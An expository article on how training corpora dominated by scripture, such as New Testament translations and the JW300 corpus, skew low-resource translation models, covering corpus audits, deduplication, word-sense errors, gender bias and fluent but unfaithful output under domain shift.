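# Training-data domain skew and out-of-distribution failures in language models

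## Registers, domains and why scripture dominates the text of many languages

A translation system or language model works best on text that resembles its training corpus, the body of text it learned from. For many of the world's roughly 7,400 languages, the only long digital text is religious, most often a New Testament. A system trained on that text learns one kind of writing, but the people who want to use it mostly need other kinds, such as news, forms, school books and medical advice. Researchers call the corpus's skew toward one kind of text "domain skew" and the resulting errors on unfamiliar text "out-of-distribution failures."

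Dhao, a language of eastern Indonesia with fewer than 5,000 speakers, is a typical case. Setiawan, Merx and Lau (2026), in *Context Volume Drives Performance*, had two sources. One was a translation of the New Testament (7,644 verses) and Genesis. The other was a grammar book, from which they extracted 1,011 example sentences and 2,377 dictionary entries.

Suppose a clinic in the area wants its leaflets translated into Dhao. They explain how many tablets to give a child with a fever, how to store the medicine and when to come back. The New Testament mentions fevers, lepers and a physician, but no dosages or refrigerators, and it uses "tablets" for the stone tablets of the covenant, not for pills. A system trained only on those verses will still produce something for every sentence of the leaflet, and a nurse who does not read Dhao cannot tell which sentences are correct.

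### Register, domain and distribution

A register is a variety of language tied to a situation of use, such as scripture, news, medical advice or casual talk. Machine-learning researchers more often speak of a domain, meaning the kind of text a corpus comes from, with source, topic, genre and style grouped together. According to *What to do about non-standard (or non-canonical) language in NLP* (2016), there is no common ground on what a domain is, and authors often use "genre", "register" and "style" interchangeably. Saunders (2021), in *Domain Adaptation and Multi-Domain Adaptation for Neural Machine Translation*, divides domain into provenance (where the text came from), topic and genre, and places register inside genre. A job advertisement and a product specification from the same company can share much of their vocabulary and still differ in genre. *Can Humans Identify Domains?* (2024)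 also treats genre and topic as two of the largest dimensions along which texts vary.

Scripture and a clinic leaflet usually differ in both topic and genre. A leaflet about leprosy would share some of its topic with the Gospels but still consist of instructions and quantities. An experiment that compares only verses with leaflets therefore cannot show whether topic or genre caused a model's failures.

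Input is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it differs systematically from the data a model was trained on. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) gives the formal version. Write x for an input and y for the right output, and treat the training data and the test data as samples from two probability distributions over pairs (x, y). The test is out-of-distribution when the two distributions differ. Since

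p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x),

the difference can lie in either factor, or in both.

In covariate shift, only p(x) changes, so the inputs are new but the right answer to any input stays the same. The word "refrigerator" occurs in the leaflet and in no verse, but its correct Dhao translation does not depend on the register. Setiawan and colleagues measured a milder case within the Bible, using the out-of-vocabulary (OOV) rate, the share of words in a test text that never occur in the training text. On the English side, the rate was 8.1% for New Testament verses kept out of training and 25.9% for the Old Testament test set.

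Concept shift is a change in p(y | x), which means the same input needs a different output. For example, "tablets" refers to stone in one register and medicine in the other. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* illustrates this with the phrase "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a review of software and praise in a review of mascara. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) uses the names for soft drinks, which vary across the United States, and adds that the right output of a translation system might likewise depend on where its users are. The name "concept shift" avoids confusion, because *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* calls this case "label shift", whereas *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) uses "label shift" for a change in how often each output occurs.

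Covariate shift and concept shift need different fixes. Under covariate shift, what the model has learned is still correct but doesn't cover enough of the new domain, whereas under concept shift, part of what it has learned is wrong in the new domain, and training on more scripture would reinforce the error. One remedy is to attach a domain label to each input so that the model can distinguish medical tablets from stone ones, which formally turns concept shift back into covariate shift. Researchers commonly assume that a change of domain involves only covariate shift. This is a simplification for medicine leaflets, which contain both words missing from scripture, such as "refrigerator", and words that have a different meaning there, such as "tablets".

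### Small, noisy or narrow

When developers complain of bad data for a language, they may mean that the corpus is small, noisy or narrow. A small corpus, like the Dhao New Testament, has too little text. A noisy corpus contains errors, such as sentence pairs that do not translate each other. For the shared task on corpus filtering at WMT, an annual machine-translation conference, the organisers released Nepali–English web text containing 40.6 million English words, called it "very noisy", and asked participants to pick out the usable pairs. A narrow corpus comes mostly from one register, regardless of how large or clean it is.

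A large corpus can still cover a narrow range of text. For Yorùbá, *The Effect of Domain and Diacritics in Yorùbá-English Neural Machine Translation* (2021) takes 459,871 sentence pairs from publications of the Jehovah's Witnesses and 30,760 from the Bible. Nearly half a million pairs is a lot for a low-resource language (one with little digital text to train on), but all of these are religious. For Guinea-Bissau Creole, *Limitations of Religious Data and the Importance of the Target Domain* (2025) draws partly on a smaller but fairly broad source, a dictionary whose example sentences deal with food, family and work.

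A translation system trained on too little text, or on noisy text, should translate everything poorly, including verses it has never seen. One trained only on scripture should translate unseen verses fairly well but leaflets poorly. A bad score on leaflets therefore doesn't reveal the cause by itself. The developer needs to test the same model on unseen text of the same kind as the training text (an in-domain test) and on text of another kind (a cross-domain test).

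Even that comparison does not isolate the effect of narrowness. Leaflets may be harder than verses for any system, and a small corpus makes narrowness worse because it supplies fewer words to carry over. A cleaner design would train two systems on equal amounts of text from different registers and test both on leaflets, but most of these languages lack the text to do this. The distinction between smallness, noise and narrowness also affects what to fund. More verses help with smallness and filtering helps with noise, but neither adds words that scripture lacks, such as "refrigerator".

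### Why so much of the text is scripture

*Toward More Meaningful Resources for Lower-resourced Languages* (2022) points out that churches and missions translate to spread their message. They do so even for languages in which no commercial publisher would see a market. Hutchinson (2024), in *Modeling the Sacred*, links this practice to the Protestant commitment to vernacular languages and to the spread of Christianity under European colonialism. Academic linguists have at times relied on the software and other infrastructure of SIL International, a US-based Bible translation organisation, and some language-technology research now similarly depends on Bible translations. Researchers use the Bible because it is the most translated book, its translators take great care, and the text is often free and already in electronic form. In August 2023 Hutchinson searched the main archive of computational-linguistics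 papers for "bible" and got between 1,920 and 3,890 results, depending on the run. Of 88 relevant papers Hutchinson then read and classified, 48% concerned at least one Indigenous language.

Verse numbering also makes scripture easier to turn into a parallel corpus, a collection of sentences paired with their translations. Developers normally have to match the sentences in one document to those in the other, and alignment software makes mistakes. Scripture is already matched by verse number, since Genesis 1:3 is Genesis 1:3 in every language. In *The eBible Corpus*, Åkerman, Baines and colleagues (2023) stored each translation as a file of 41,899 lines, one verse per line, so that line n of any file translates line n of any other. They first had to reconcile six numbering traditions, including the English and the Russian Orthodox, and mark where translators had merged verses. Their corpus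 holds 1,009 translations in 833 languages, while the earliest collection they mention, from 1999, covered 13 languages.

The Jehovah's Witnesses supply the other large body of religious text. *JW300* (Agić and Vulić, 2019) collects the group's publications from jw.org, mainly the magazines *Watchtower* and *Awake!*, in over 300 languages, with an average of around 100,000 parallel sentences per language pair. *Limitations of Religious Data and the Importance of the Target Domain* classes the *Watchtower* as "semi-religious" because it is less formal than the Bible and also discusses money, transport, relationships and technology. *Neural machine translation for low-resource languages* (2017) cites earlier evidence that the magazine's more modern style and consistent translation can make it better training text than the Bible for other domains, even when it is shorter.

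The magazines lack verse numbers, and *Pre-Trained Multilingual Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2022) reports that native speakers judged JW300's automatic alignment poor for the non-Latin-script languages the paper covers, although other researchers had confirmed its quality for African languages. Copyright is also a problem. Masakhane, a grassroots African language-technology project, trained translation models on JW300 until 2023, when, according to Hutchinson, it was advised that this breached copyright. Masakhane asked the Jehovah's Witnesses for permission, and they declined. Many Bible translations are restricted too, with 699 of the 1,009 in the eBible corpus under a licence that prohibits commercial use and derivative works.

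Most languages have the New Testament but not the other three quarters of the Bible. Translators begin with the New Testament because it holds the theological core and serves new churches first, and they often start with the Gospel of Mark. Setiawan and colleagues cite an August 2025 count of 2,574 languages with a complete New Testament and 776 with a complete Old Testament. Translation agencies list much lower numbers for New Testaments because they count differently. Wycliffe Bible Translators (2025) enters each language in only one category, so a language with a full Bible is left out of the New Testament column, and the two columns have to be added. The same holds for the January counts by Wycliffe Bible Translators (2026) and in United Bible Societies' *Translation Statistics Report 2025* (2026). The newest figures, from September 2026, appear in Christian Today's *Wycliffe celebrates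 ‘remarkable moment’ as Bible translation advances at rapid pace*. The table puts these counts side by side. Its last column is a sum, except in the August row, where the middle figure is calculated by subtraction instead.

| Count | Source | Full Bible | New Testament but no full Bible | Any complete New Testament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Wycliffe Bible Translators | 777 | 1,790 | 2,567 |
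| August 2025 | Setiawan and colleagues | 776 | 1,798 | 2,574 |
| January 2026 | Wycliffe Bible Translators | 792 | 1,817 | 2,609 |
| January 2026 | United Bible Societies | 795 | 1,815 | 2,610 |
| September 2026 | Christian Today | 807 | 1,844 | 2,651 |

The middle column counts the languages in roughly Dhao's position. It is growing because translators finish New Testaments faster than whole Bibles, and more languages will join it. Wycliffe Global Alliance's *2025 Global Scripture Access* (2025) reports that work was in progress in 4,457 languages in August 2025, and that 1,712 of them did not yet have a single verse.

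### How the models learn, and how to read their scores

A translation model learns from a parallel corpus. Software first cuts every sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words: frequent words stay whole and rare ones fall into fragments. The model, these days usually a neural network of the type known as a Transformer, takes the source sentence x and the beginning of the translation, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so as to reduce

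−Σⱼ log p(yⱼ | y₁ … yⱼ₋₁, x),

which means making each token of the human translation more probable, given the source and the tokens before it. In use the parameters stay fixed and the model builds its output one token at a time. A typical language model learns the same way without the source sentence: it predicts the next token of a text from the tokens so far.

The training loss is computed only on the training text, so a model that learns Dhao from the New Testament is trained only to make New Testament phrasing probable. It will still produce output when asked to translate "refrigerator", because it receives the word as a sequence of subword tokens, but it has never had to translate that sequence into Dhao.

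Developers seldom train a model from scratch for a particular use. They usually take one that has been pre-trained on broad data, often in many languages, and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of data for that use. Setiawan and colleagues took a version of NLLB, Meta's translation model for about 200 languages, fine-tuned it on 95% of the Dhao New Testament and kept 5% for the in-domain test. Unlike a model trained only on those verses, the pre-trained model may have seen the word "refrigerator" in English, but all the Dhao it has seen is scripture. Fine-tuning is fast, but Saunders warns that it can cause forgetting, in which a model loses an ability it already had.

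Evaluators usually score a translation by comparing it with a reference translation made by a human. BLEU measures how many of the output's word sequences, from one to four words long, also occur in the reference, and penalises output that is too short. chrF compares sequences of characters instead, so a correct stem with a wrong ending earns partial credit, and it also measures how much of the reference the output covers. chrF++ adds single words and word pairs. All three run from 0 to 100. COMET is a neural network trained on human judgements of translations. It estimates quality from meaning, so it can credit a good paraphrase, but it is hard to trust for a language that was missing from its training text, as is usually the case here.

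Scores from different measures are not interchangeable. Åkerman and colleagues scored the same outputs with ordinary BLEU and with spBLEU, a variant that counts pieces of words, and the two differed by 18.1 points for one Dravidian language pair. Between New Testament verses and Genesis, the Dhao system's score fell 70% on spBLEU (from 25.19 to 7.66) but 25% on chrF++ (from 36.17 to 27.11), though both measures were applied to the same translations. This is partly because chrF++ scores rarely come near zero. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general language model with no evident knowledge of Dhao, still scored 18.84 on chrF++ when asked to translate Genesis directly, against 2.98 on spBLEU. If 18.84 is roughly the score of a system that doesn't know Dhao, the fine-tuned system lost about half of its advantage over such a system.

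Genesis is still scripture, and its published translation can serve as the reference. The clinic has no reference translations of its leaflets, so it cannot compute BLEU or chrF until a Dhao speaker translates some by hand.

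## Finding out what a corpus contains

A developer can learn a lot from the training corpus before paying anyone to translate leaflets for a test. The Dhao New Testament needs little inspection because its contents are already known. Most corpora for language models, however, come from web crawls. Software downloads the pages, guesses the language of each and sorts them by language. It keeps each page's web address but doesn't record its register, so someone has to work out the register afterwards.

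### An audit, step by step

As an example, an invented language has a corpus of 1,000 web pages, each counted as one document. The auditor first totals the documents and words for each web address, then labels the largest sites by register. The table shows this first count beside what remains after the auditor removes duplicates and pages in the wrong language.

| Source | Register | Documents, first count | Words, first count | Documents kept | Words kept |
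|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bible site A (New Testament by chapter) | scripture | 260 | 180,000 | 260 | 180,000 |
| Bible site B (New Testament by book) | scripture | 27 | 180,000 | 0 | 0 |
| jw.org | religious magazines | 53 | 53,000 | 53 | 53,000 |
| Blog | sermons | 20 | 8,000 | 20 | 8,000 |
| Wikipedia | encyclopedia | 480 | 24,000 | 280 | 14,000 |
| News site | news | 120 | 36,000 | 80 | 24,000 |
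| Forum | casual talk | 40 | 4,000 | 40 | 4,000 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 485,000 | 733 | 283,000 |

In the first count, religious text accounts for 36% of the documents but 87% of the words. A page from a Bible site holds a whole chapter or book, whereas the average Wikipedia page here has 50 words. Since a model learns from every token, the share of words is the better guide to what it will learn. Page lengths differ just as much in real corpora. *MADLAD-400* (Kudugunta, Caswell and colleagues, 2023) describes a web dataset with 71 documents in Batak Angkola and seven in Banggai, both languages of Indonesia. The seven Banggai documents contain more text than the 71 in Batak Angkola (391,100 characters against 337,800).

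A web address only hints at a page's register, so the auditor also has to read a random sample of pages. The blog in the table might look secular from its address, but its posts are sermons. If all 1,000 pages had an equal chance of selection, nearly half the sample would be short Wikipedia entries. It is better to draw some pages from every large site, or to make each page's chance of selection proportional to its length.

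Bible sites A and B carry the same translation, and counting it twice exaggerates both the size of the corpus and the share of scripture. Developers often remove copies automatically with a method known as MinHash, as Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) did in *FineWeb2*, a web dataset for well over 1,000 languages. MinHash treats each document as the set of its five-word sequences. The overlap s between two documents is the number of sequences they share, divided by the number that occur in either. With the settings Penedo and colleagues chose, the software computes 14 groups of eight numbers for each document. Any one of these numbers agrees between two documents with probability s, and the software treats the documents as copies if all eight numbers agree in at least one group. The chance of catching a pair is therefore

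1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴,

which comes to 77% for an overlap of 0.75 but only 5% for an overlap of 0.5.

This method works badly on scripture. Site A has one page per chapter and site B has one page per book, so a chapter typically contains only about a tenth of the book's five-word sequences, and the software almost never matches the two. The software can also miss revised editions. If a reviser replaces one word in ten at random, 59% of the five-word sequences survive, the overlap falls to 0.42, and the chance of matching the two editions is about 1%. If the reviser replaces only one word in fifty, the chance is 97%. An auditor should therefore compare Bible text verse by verse, using the verse numbers. An independent translation of the same book is worth keeping because its wording is new, but it still counts as scripture.

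The language label needs checking too. Labels are especially unreliable for a small language with a large relative, because the software mistakes pages in the large language for the small one. According to Penedo and colleagues, such pages sometimes make up more than 90% of a small language's corpus. To detect them, the team listed words that are common in one language and uncommon in others, then counted the documents that contained none of that language's words. These documents made up more than 10% of the corpus for roughly a third of about 1,900 languages. For those languages, the team deleted them unless the web address pointed to the right language, for example by including its name.

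Checking the script takes even less work. *Toward More Meaningful Resources for Lower-resourced Languages* examines the names listed for Inuktitut, a language of the Canadian Arctic, in Wikidata, a database that accompanies Wikipedia. Only 429 of the 25,222 names use the official Inuktitut syllabics, and 97% are identical to the English name.

In the invented corpus, a speaker of the language finds that 200 Wikipedia pages and 40 news pages are mislabelled and are in the national language instead. Removing site B had lowered the religious share of words from 87% to 79%. The mislabelled pages are all secular, so removing them raises the share to 85%. Religious documents now make up 45% of all documents in the corpus.

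The auditor should report these cleaned shares by both words and documents, with a separate line for each register. Here scripture supplies 64% of the words, magazines and sermons 22%, news 8%, Wikipedia 5% and the forum 1%. None of the sources is medical, which is probably the most useful finding for a clinic. Measuring how far the corpus is from a leaflet requires a separate statistical comparison of their vocabularies.

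Later filtering and repetition can change the shares again. Kudugunta and colleagues tried a filter for toxic language whose word lists included "mercy", "purity" and "kafir" (an Arabic word for an unbeliever). These are ordinary words in the Qur'an, one of their sources for languages such as Indonesian and Urdu. Penedo and colleagues repeated some documents up to ten times, depending on how many copies the crawl had contained. An audit should therefore cover the final training text, including repetitions.

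### Two audits across hundreds of languages

Penedo and colleagues at Hugging Face and the Swiss university EPFL built FineWeb2 from 96 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It covers 1,868 language-script pairs, so a language written in two scripts counts twice. In 1,320 of these pairs (70%), more than half of the documents come from Bible- or Wikipedia-related sites. The researchers attribute this mostly to the Bible sites, since Wikipedia supplies only a small fraction of the documents for most languages.

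The 70% is a share of language-script pairs, not of text. Russian accounts for 5.8 of the dataset's 20 terabytes, while 642 pairs have 100 documents or fewer each.

The team calculated the figure by counting documents by site for each low-resource language, averaging each site's share across languages, and labelling the top sites by hand. The list has 39 Bible-related sites and four that belong to Wikipedia and its sister projects. After cleaning, Bible site A, jw.org and Wikipedia together supply 81% of the invented corpus's documents, so this method would place its language among the 1,320. If the team had left out Wikipedia, the language would have fallen below the halfway mark, because the two Bible-related sites supply only 43% of its documents, even though they supply 82% of its words.

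Counting documents misstates scripture's share of the text where Bible pages are longer or shorter than the others. The hand-made list also misses small sites, such as the sermon blog, and classes jw.org as a Bible site, although much of its text is magazine articles. These errors can raise or lower the 70% figure, which is best read as a rough estimate of the share of languages whose web text comes mostly from one or two kinds of site.

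Some of the skew may come from the software that identifies languages. Penedo and colleagues point out that for many languages, the Bible was the only clean text available to train it. In those languages, it probably recognises scripture more reliably than casual writing, and may label a forum post as another language. If so, the web holds more secular text in these languages than FineWeb2 does, though the 70% figure doesn't show how much more.

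Kudugunta and colleagues at Google audited a preliminary version of MADLAD-400, which was built from Common Crawl and covered 498 languages. Two team members divided the languages between them and looked at 20 documents for each. They noted significant amounts of Bible text in 141 languages (28%), Jehovah's Witnesses text in 37, and text from the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints in two. A language can appear in more than one of these counts. The team then dropped 79 languages, which left 419 in the published dataset.

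Reading the text can reveal things that a list of sites does not show, but this was a quick look by two readers who did not speak most of the languages. Notes such as "100% Bible" were optional, and the paper does not define "significant", so the number of languages with a lot of Bible text may well be higher than 141.

Twenty documents also allow only a rough estimate. If ten of them are scripture, the true share could plausibly lie between 27% and 73%. A source that supplies a tenth of the documents will be missing from 12% of such samples. A sample of twenty was reasonable for a survey of 498 languages, but a developer auditing one language can read 100 documents, which narrows the scripture range to about 40–60%.

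The 28% and 70% figures are compatible. MADLAD-400 started from roughly the 500 languages with the most text in an earlier web crawl, while FineWeb2 covers many smaller languages, which have less text on the web besides scripture. The FineWeb2 figure also includes Wikipedia.

### The rise and withdrawal of JW300

Researchers quickly adopted JW300, a corpus of Jehovah's Witnesses publications, because it was by far the largest source of parallel text for many language pairs. It has about 109 million sentences in 343 languages, 101 of them African. *Contextual Text Embeddings for Twi* (2021) compares it with OPUS, a large public collection of parallel text. For English and German, OPUS had over 100 million sentence pairs and JW300 had 2.1 million. But for Afrikaans and Croatian, JW300 had 990,000 and OPUS had 300,000. By March 2024, according to Hutchinson, researchers had cited JW300 more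 than 180 times.

*The Low-Resource Double Bind* (2021), an experiment on shrinking translation models, is typical of how researchers used JW300. All the training text came from JW300 because it was the largest source that covered every language in the experiment. The main test sentences came from it too, so the scores measured in-domain performance and would overstate general translation quality. The team tested the models separately on text from other sources.

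Anyone could download the JW300 corpus from OPUS, and few users seem to have checked the terms of the original website. In 2023, the African project Masakhane got legal advice from the Centre for Intellectual Property and Information Technology (CIPIT) in Nairobi. CIPIT found that the copyright notice on jw.org explicitly prohibited text and data mining, according to the case study *Masakhane*. After the Jehovah's Witnesses refused permission, Masakhane stopped using the corpus and turned to text produced by its own community, according to CIPIT's *“AI for Good” Case 1*.

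An audit should therefore record each source's terms of use next to its register. In the invented corpus, dropping jw.org would remove 19% of the remaining words and raise the share of scripture from 64% to 78%. The corpus would lose the more modern part of its religious text and become narrower.

Sources disagree even about the register of JW300. CIPIT describes it as mainly Bible translations, and FineWeb2's list implies something similar. *A Systematic Review of NLP for Ghanaian Languages* (Issaka, Rosas Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) describes it as mostly magazine text on a range of subjects, which is closer to how its creators assembled it. An auditor can settle the question for a single language by reading a few dozen pages.

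For the same review, Issaka and colleagues ran searches in July 2026 and selected 36 core papers on Ghanaian languages. Nine of the papers used Bible text and two used JW300. Another group took much of its corpus from Seventh-day Adventist study booklets, which cover a wider range of present-day subjects than the Bible. A developer who downloads a dataset from one of these projects may not see any religious web address, and so has to trace the text back to its origin.

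### When another register dominates

An auditor who looks only for religious text will miss other kinds of skew, such as the common skew towards official documents, which governments and international bodies have to translate. *JParaCrawl v3.0* (2022) lists the documents of international organisations, such as the United Nations, as a typical source of parallel text. *The JRC-Acquis* presented a corpus of European Union law in the twenty languages that were official at the time, plus Romanian, and no other parallel corpus of that size then covered so many languages. Inuktitut has a substantial amount of parallel text, but it comes from the government domain. A system trained on such text would probably handle a regulation on medicines well but a mother's description of her child's fever badly.

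Parliamentary records are closer to speech, although the speech is formal and concerns public business. Film subtitles are nearly the opposite, with short, informal lines that often make little sense without the picture. News covers more topics than either, but the label "news" can mislead. *Pre-Trained Multilingual Sequence-to-Sequence Models* uses PMIndia, a corpus of news updates in English and 13 other languages of India. The updates all come from the Prime Minister's website, so they reflect the view of one office.

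Wikipedia is the largest source for a few languages in FineWeb2. Wikipedia covers many topics, but nearly all of its text is third-person exposition, without instructions or conversation. In small Wikipedias, the auditor also has to check how the articles were written, because some editors use bots that create thousands of short articles by filling names and numbers into a template, and some publish machine translations from larger editions.

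Names in Wikidata suggest how extensive automatic editing can be. Asturian, which has between 100,000 and 450,000 speakers in Spain, has over five million names there, more than any language except English, Dutch and Spanish. *Toward More Meaningful Resources for Lower-resourced Languages* finds that 97% of them are identical to the English ones and suggests that they may have been copied automatically. The match alone is weak evidence of copying, since 93.5% of the Spanish names are also identical to the English ones. Copying is likely because the number of Asturian names is far out of proportion to the number of speakers.

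An auditor can easily find template articles by replacing all names and numbers with placeholders and looking for pages that become identical. Thousands of such pages may teach a model little more than one sentence pattern, so they should count as a single source. Machine-translated articles are harder to spot without a fluent speaker, and they do more damage because a model trained on them learns the translation system's mistakes as correct usage.

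## How a narrow corpus distorts what a model learns

Once an audit has shown that a corpus is mostly scripture, the developer can predict some of the errors a model will learn from it. The simplest involve single words. Irvine, Morgan and colleagues (2013), in *Measuring Machine Translation Errors in New Domains*, took a French–English system trained on 8.1 million sentence pairs from the Canadian parliament and tested it on news, scientific abstracts, film subtitles and drug guidelines. The system translated one guideline's heading, "mode et voie(s) d'administration" ("method and route(s) of administration"), as "fashion and voie(s) of directors".

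The form "voie(s)" never occurs in the parliamentary text, so the system copied it. "Mode" occurs there, but never as the counterpart of "method". For "administration", the system had learned the right translation but gave "directors" a higher probability.

Irvine and colleagues used software to count translation errors. The system translated 56% of the words in the drug guidelines correctly, compared with 68% in parliamentary text. Of the remaining words in the guidelines, 9% of the total were missing from the training text, 16% were known words whose correct translation was missing, and 19% were words for which the system had the correct translation but chose another. The 16% overstates the number of new meanings, because it also includes new grammatical forms of familiar English words. The change of domain doesn't account for the whole 19%, since choosing the wrong translation was also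 the most common error in parliamentary text.

Adding medical text to the training data cut the share of missing words from 9% to 4%. The new system got some of the missing words right, but about as many stayed wrong because the added text contained them without the translations they needed. A developer who collects clinic vocabulary for Dhao therefore needs example sentences that cover each word's uses, not just a word list.

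The translation system trained on parliamentary text was a statistical one, an older kind that copies unknown words into its output, where a reader can see them. A neural system instead builds a translation from fragments of the unknown word, so the reader may not notice that anything is wrong.

### Words with two senses

Suppose a developer adds a few clinic sentences to a corpus of scripture. The English word "tablets" now occurs 500 times in the sense of stone tablets and 10 times in the sense of pills, a ratio of 50 to 1. The model has to translate "Swallow the tablets after a meal" into a language with a different word for each. Assume that such a context is ten times as likely to surround pills as stone. Bayes' rule multiplies the two ratios:

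stone : pills = (50 : 1) × (1 : 10) = 5 : 1.

The model gives the word for stone tablets a probability of 83% and the word for pills 17%. Translation software normally outputs the most probable word, so the leaflet's instructions to patients will use the word for stone tablets every time, not just 83% of the time.

If both senses were equally common in the training text, the same context would settle the matter the other way:

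stone : pills = (1 : 1) × (1 : 10) = 1 : 10,

which gives the word for pills a probability of 91%.

The odds of 5 to 1 are correct for the corpus of scripture but wrong for the clinic, where "tablets" nearly always means pills. To change the result in this example, the developer needs 41 more clinic sentences with the word, which brings the ratio just below 10 to 1. If the corpus has no examples of the pill sense, as in the Dhao New Testament, no context can make the model use it.

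The calculation treats the strength of the context as fixed, but a real model has to learn that strength too. It may not learn from ten examples that swallowing goes with pills, and the context would then count for less than 10 to 1. Balanced text helps by making the pill sense more common and by showing the model more of the contexts that go with it.

The translation system trained on parliamentary text had the same difficulty. After Irvine and colleagues added medical text, the system learned translations it had lacked for many words, but it translated only about half of those words correctly. For the rest, it still assigned the old translation a higher probability.

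In *Simplifying the Bible and Wikipedia Using Statistical Machine Translation*, Jo (2017) trained a statistical system to turn the Easy-to-Read Version of the Bible into the English of the King James Version, then tested it on sentences from a university course website. The system changed an invitation to post questions on Piazza, a discussion forum, so that the questions were "on the gallows", probably because some of the posts in the Easy-to-Read Version are used for hanging people. It also changed "Welcome" to "Blessed" and, in one of Aesop's fables, "possible" to "impossible". Jo gives only a handful of examples, so we can't tell from them how common such errors are.

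### Habits of the target text

Narrow training text also affects how a model puts sentences together. A translation model assigns a probability to a whole translation y of a source sentence x by multiplying the probabilities of its words:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | y₁, x) · … · p(yₙ | y₁ … yₙ₋₁, x).

Bayes' rule separates the influence of the source from that of the words already written:

p(yⱼ | y₁ … yⱼ₋₁, x) = p(yⱼ | y₁ … yⱼ₋₁) · [p(x | y₁ … yⱼ) / p(x | y₁ … yⱼ₋₁)].

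The term before the brackets is the probability of the next word given only the preceding target words, and it reflects which words usually follow others in the target text. The ratio in brackets is the evidence from the source, and it exceeds 1 if the word makes the source sentence more likely. A neural network does not calculate the two separately, but the formula shows what happens when the source is unfamiliar. If the model has learned nothing about the source words, the ratio is close to 1 for every candidate, and the model picks the next word from the patterns of the target text alone. After "the kingdom of", a model trained on English scripture would then continue with "God" or "heaven" almost regardless of the input.

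Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, measured how much the source sentence and the words generated so far each contribute to a model's choice of the next word. Their method starts from the model's score for the word it chose and works back through the network, dividing the score among the inputs at every layer. The two shares add up to 1. In an English–French model, the source's share fell as the translation grew longer and dropped sharply at the last step, when the model produced the end-of-sentence marker.

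Sentence length may therefore be especially likely to follow habits learned in training. In Jo's data, a verse averages 29 words in the King James Version and 31 in the Easy-to-Read Version, which uses shorter sentences but keeps all the content. An instruction such as "Store in a cool place" has five words. A model trained on verses has few translations that short in its training data, so it may add words. This is an inference from Voita and colleagues' result, since they did not test a change of domain.

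Whether a model learns archaic grammar from the Bible depends on the edition. *Evaluating prose style transfer with the Bible* (2017) presents 34 English versions with clearly different styles, although Issaka and colleagues describe religious corpora in general as archaic. Jo's system learned from the King James, one of the oldest of these versions, and replaced "you" with "thee" and "thou". A developer who translates into English can avoid this by choosing a modern version. But many small languages have only one translation, and *ParCourE* (2021), which presents a tool for exploring a parallel Bible corpus, warns that the language in the corpus may be outdated.

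Even a modern edition of the Bible keeps other features of biblical style. In *Neural Machine Translation for Low-Resource Tangkhul–English*, Vashai and Maiti (2026) built two systems for Tangkhul, a language of northeast India, from 38,336 sentence pairs, most of them from the Bible. They describe the text as full of names, set phrases and formal constructions such as the passive. The smaller system did best on short sentences, common biblical phrases and names like Elijah that are the same in both languages. Leaflets contain few of those phrases and names, so a good average score on verses is weak evidence that a system will translate leaflets well.

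### People and roles

Some source sentences lack information that the translation must express. Hungarian has one pronoun for "he" and "she", so a translator into English must choose between them. The ratio in brackets is then 1 for both pronouns, and the model outputs whichever was more common in similar training sentences. *Gender Bias in Machine Translation and The Era of Large Language Models* (2024) reports an experiment with Google Translate on sentences about occupations in 12 languages like this. The English output had even fewer female pronouns than employment statistics would suggest.

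Patterns in the training data can also outweigh a gender stated in the source, as they outweighed the context in the "tablets" example. *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (2019) describes English sentences whose context shows that a doctor is a woman, but which a biased system may still translate with the masculine Spanish "el doctor".

In the New Testament, the priests, soldiers and tax collectors are men, so a model trained on it should lean towards masculine forms for such roles. The model could also pick up opinions from the text. Hutchinson argues that models tend to reproduce the values in their training text, and *ParCourE* notes that many people do not share the Bible's views on divorce and homosexuality.

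None of these works measures how training on scripture affects gender bias in a translation model, and a high bias score would not prove that scripture caused the bias. *Natural Language Processing for Tigrinya* (2025) cites a test in which 80% of the translated sentences showed gender bias. It attributes this to the language's grammar, which often defaults to the masculine. For speech recognition, *Scaling Speech Technology to 1,000+ Languages* (2023) reports "only little bias" in models trained on New Testament readings, compared with models trained on other domains. This result may not carry over to translation, because a recording usually leaves much less doubt about the next word than a source sentence does.

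To test for the effect, a developer could train one model on scripture and another on the same amount of other text, give both the same gender-neutral sentences about jobs, and count the masculine forms in each model's output.

### Fluent output unrelated to the source

If a model keeps producing words from patterns it learned in training rather than from the source, its whole output may be unrelated to it, which researchers call hallucination. Two experiments from 2019 and 2020 showed how closely hallucination is tied to a change of domain. Both used models trained from scratch, mainly on medical text.

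In *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation* (2019), Müller, Rios and Sennrich trained a statistical translation system and a neural one on 1.1 million German–English sentence pairs from medical documents, then tested both on unseen medical text and on four other domains. As a check, they also trained a neural system on all five domains together. The table shows the BLEU scores next to the share of words in each test set that were missing from the medical training text.

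| Test text | Missing words | Statistical, medical only | Neural, medical only | Neural, all domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 2.4% | 58.4 | 61.5 | 61.4 |
| Law | 9.4% | 19.8 | 25.3 | 62.3 |
| Software | 20.1% | 21.4 | 17.1 | 44.7 |
| Film subtitles | 18.2% | 4.7 | 3.4 | 18.5 |
| Qur'an | 18.6% | 1.4 | 1.1 | 15.9 |

Missing words alone do not explain the losses. The software text has the most missing words, yet both systems scored far higher on it than on the subtitles or the Qur'an. Legal text is not harder to translate than medical text either, since the system trained on all domains did equally well on both. That system still scored below 20 on the subtitles and the Qur'an, so part of their low score probably comes from the texts themselves.

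The two medical systems had almost the same average score outside their domain (11.8 and 11.7), but they failed differently. Müller and colleagues describe the statistical output as mostly adequate but not fluent, and the neural output as mostly fluent but not adequate. One of the researchers judged 100 sentences per domain without knowing which system had produced them. These judgements support the contrast but not the word "mostly". Outside the medical domain, 57% of the statistical translations were inadequate, compared with 84% of the neural ones. On the Qur'an, 36% of the neural translations were fluent, compared with 2% of the statistical ones.

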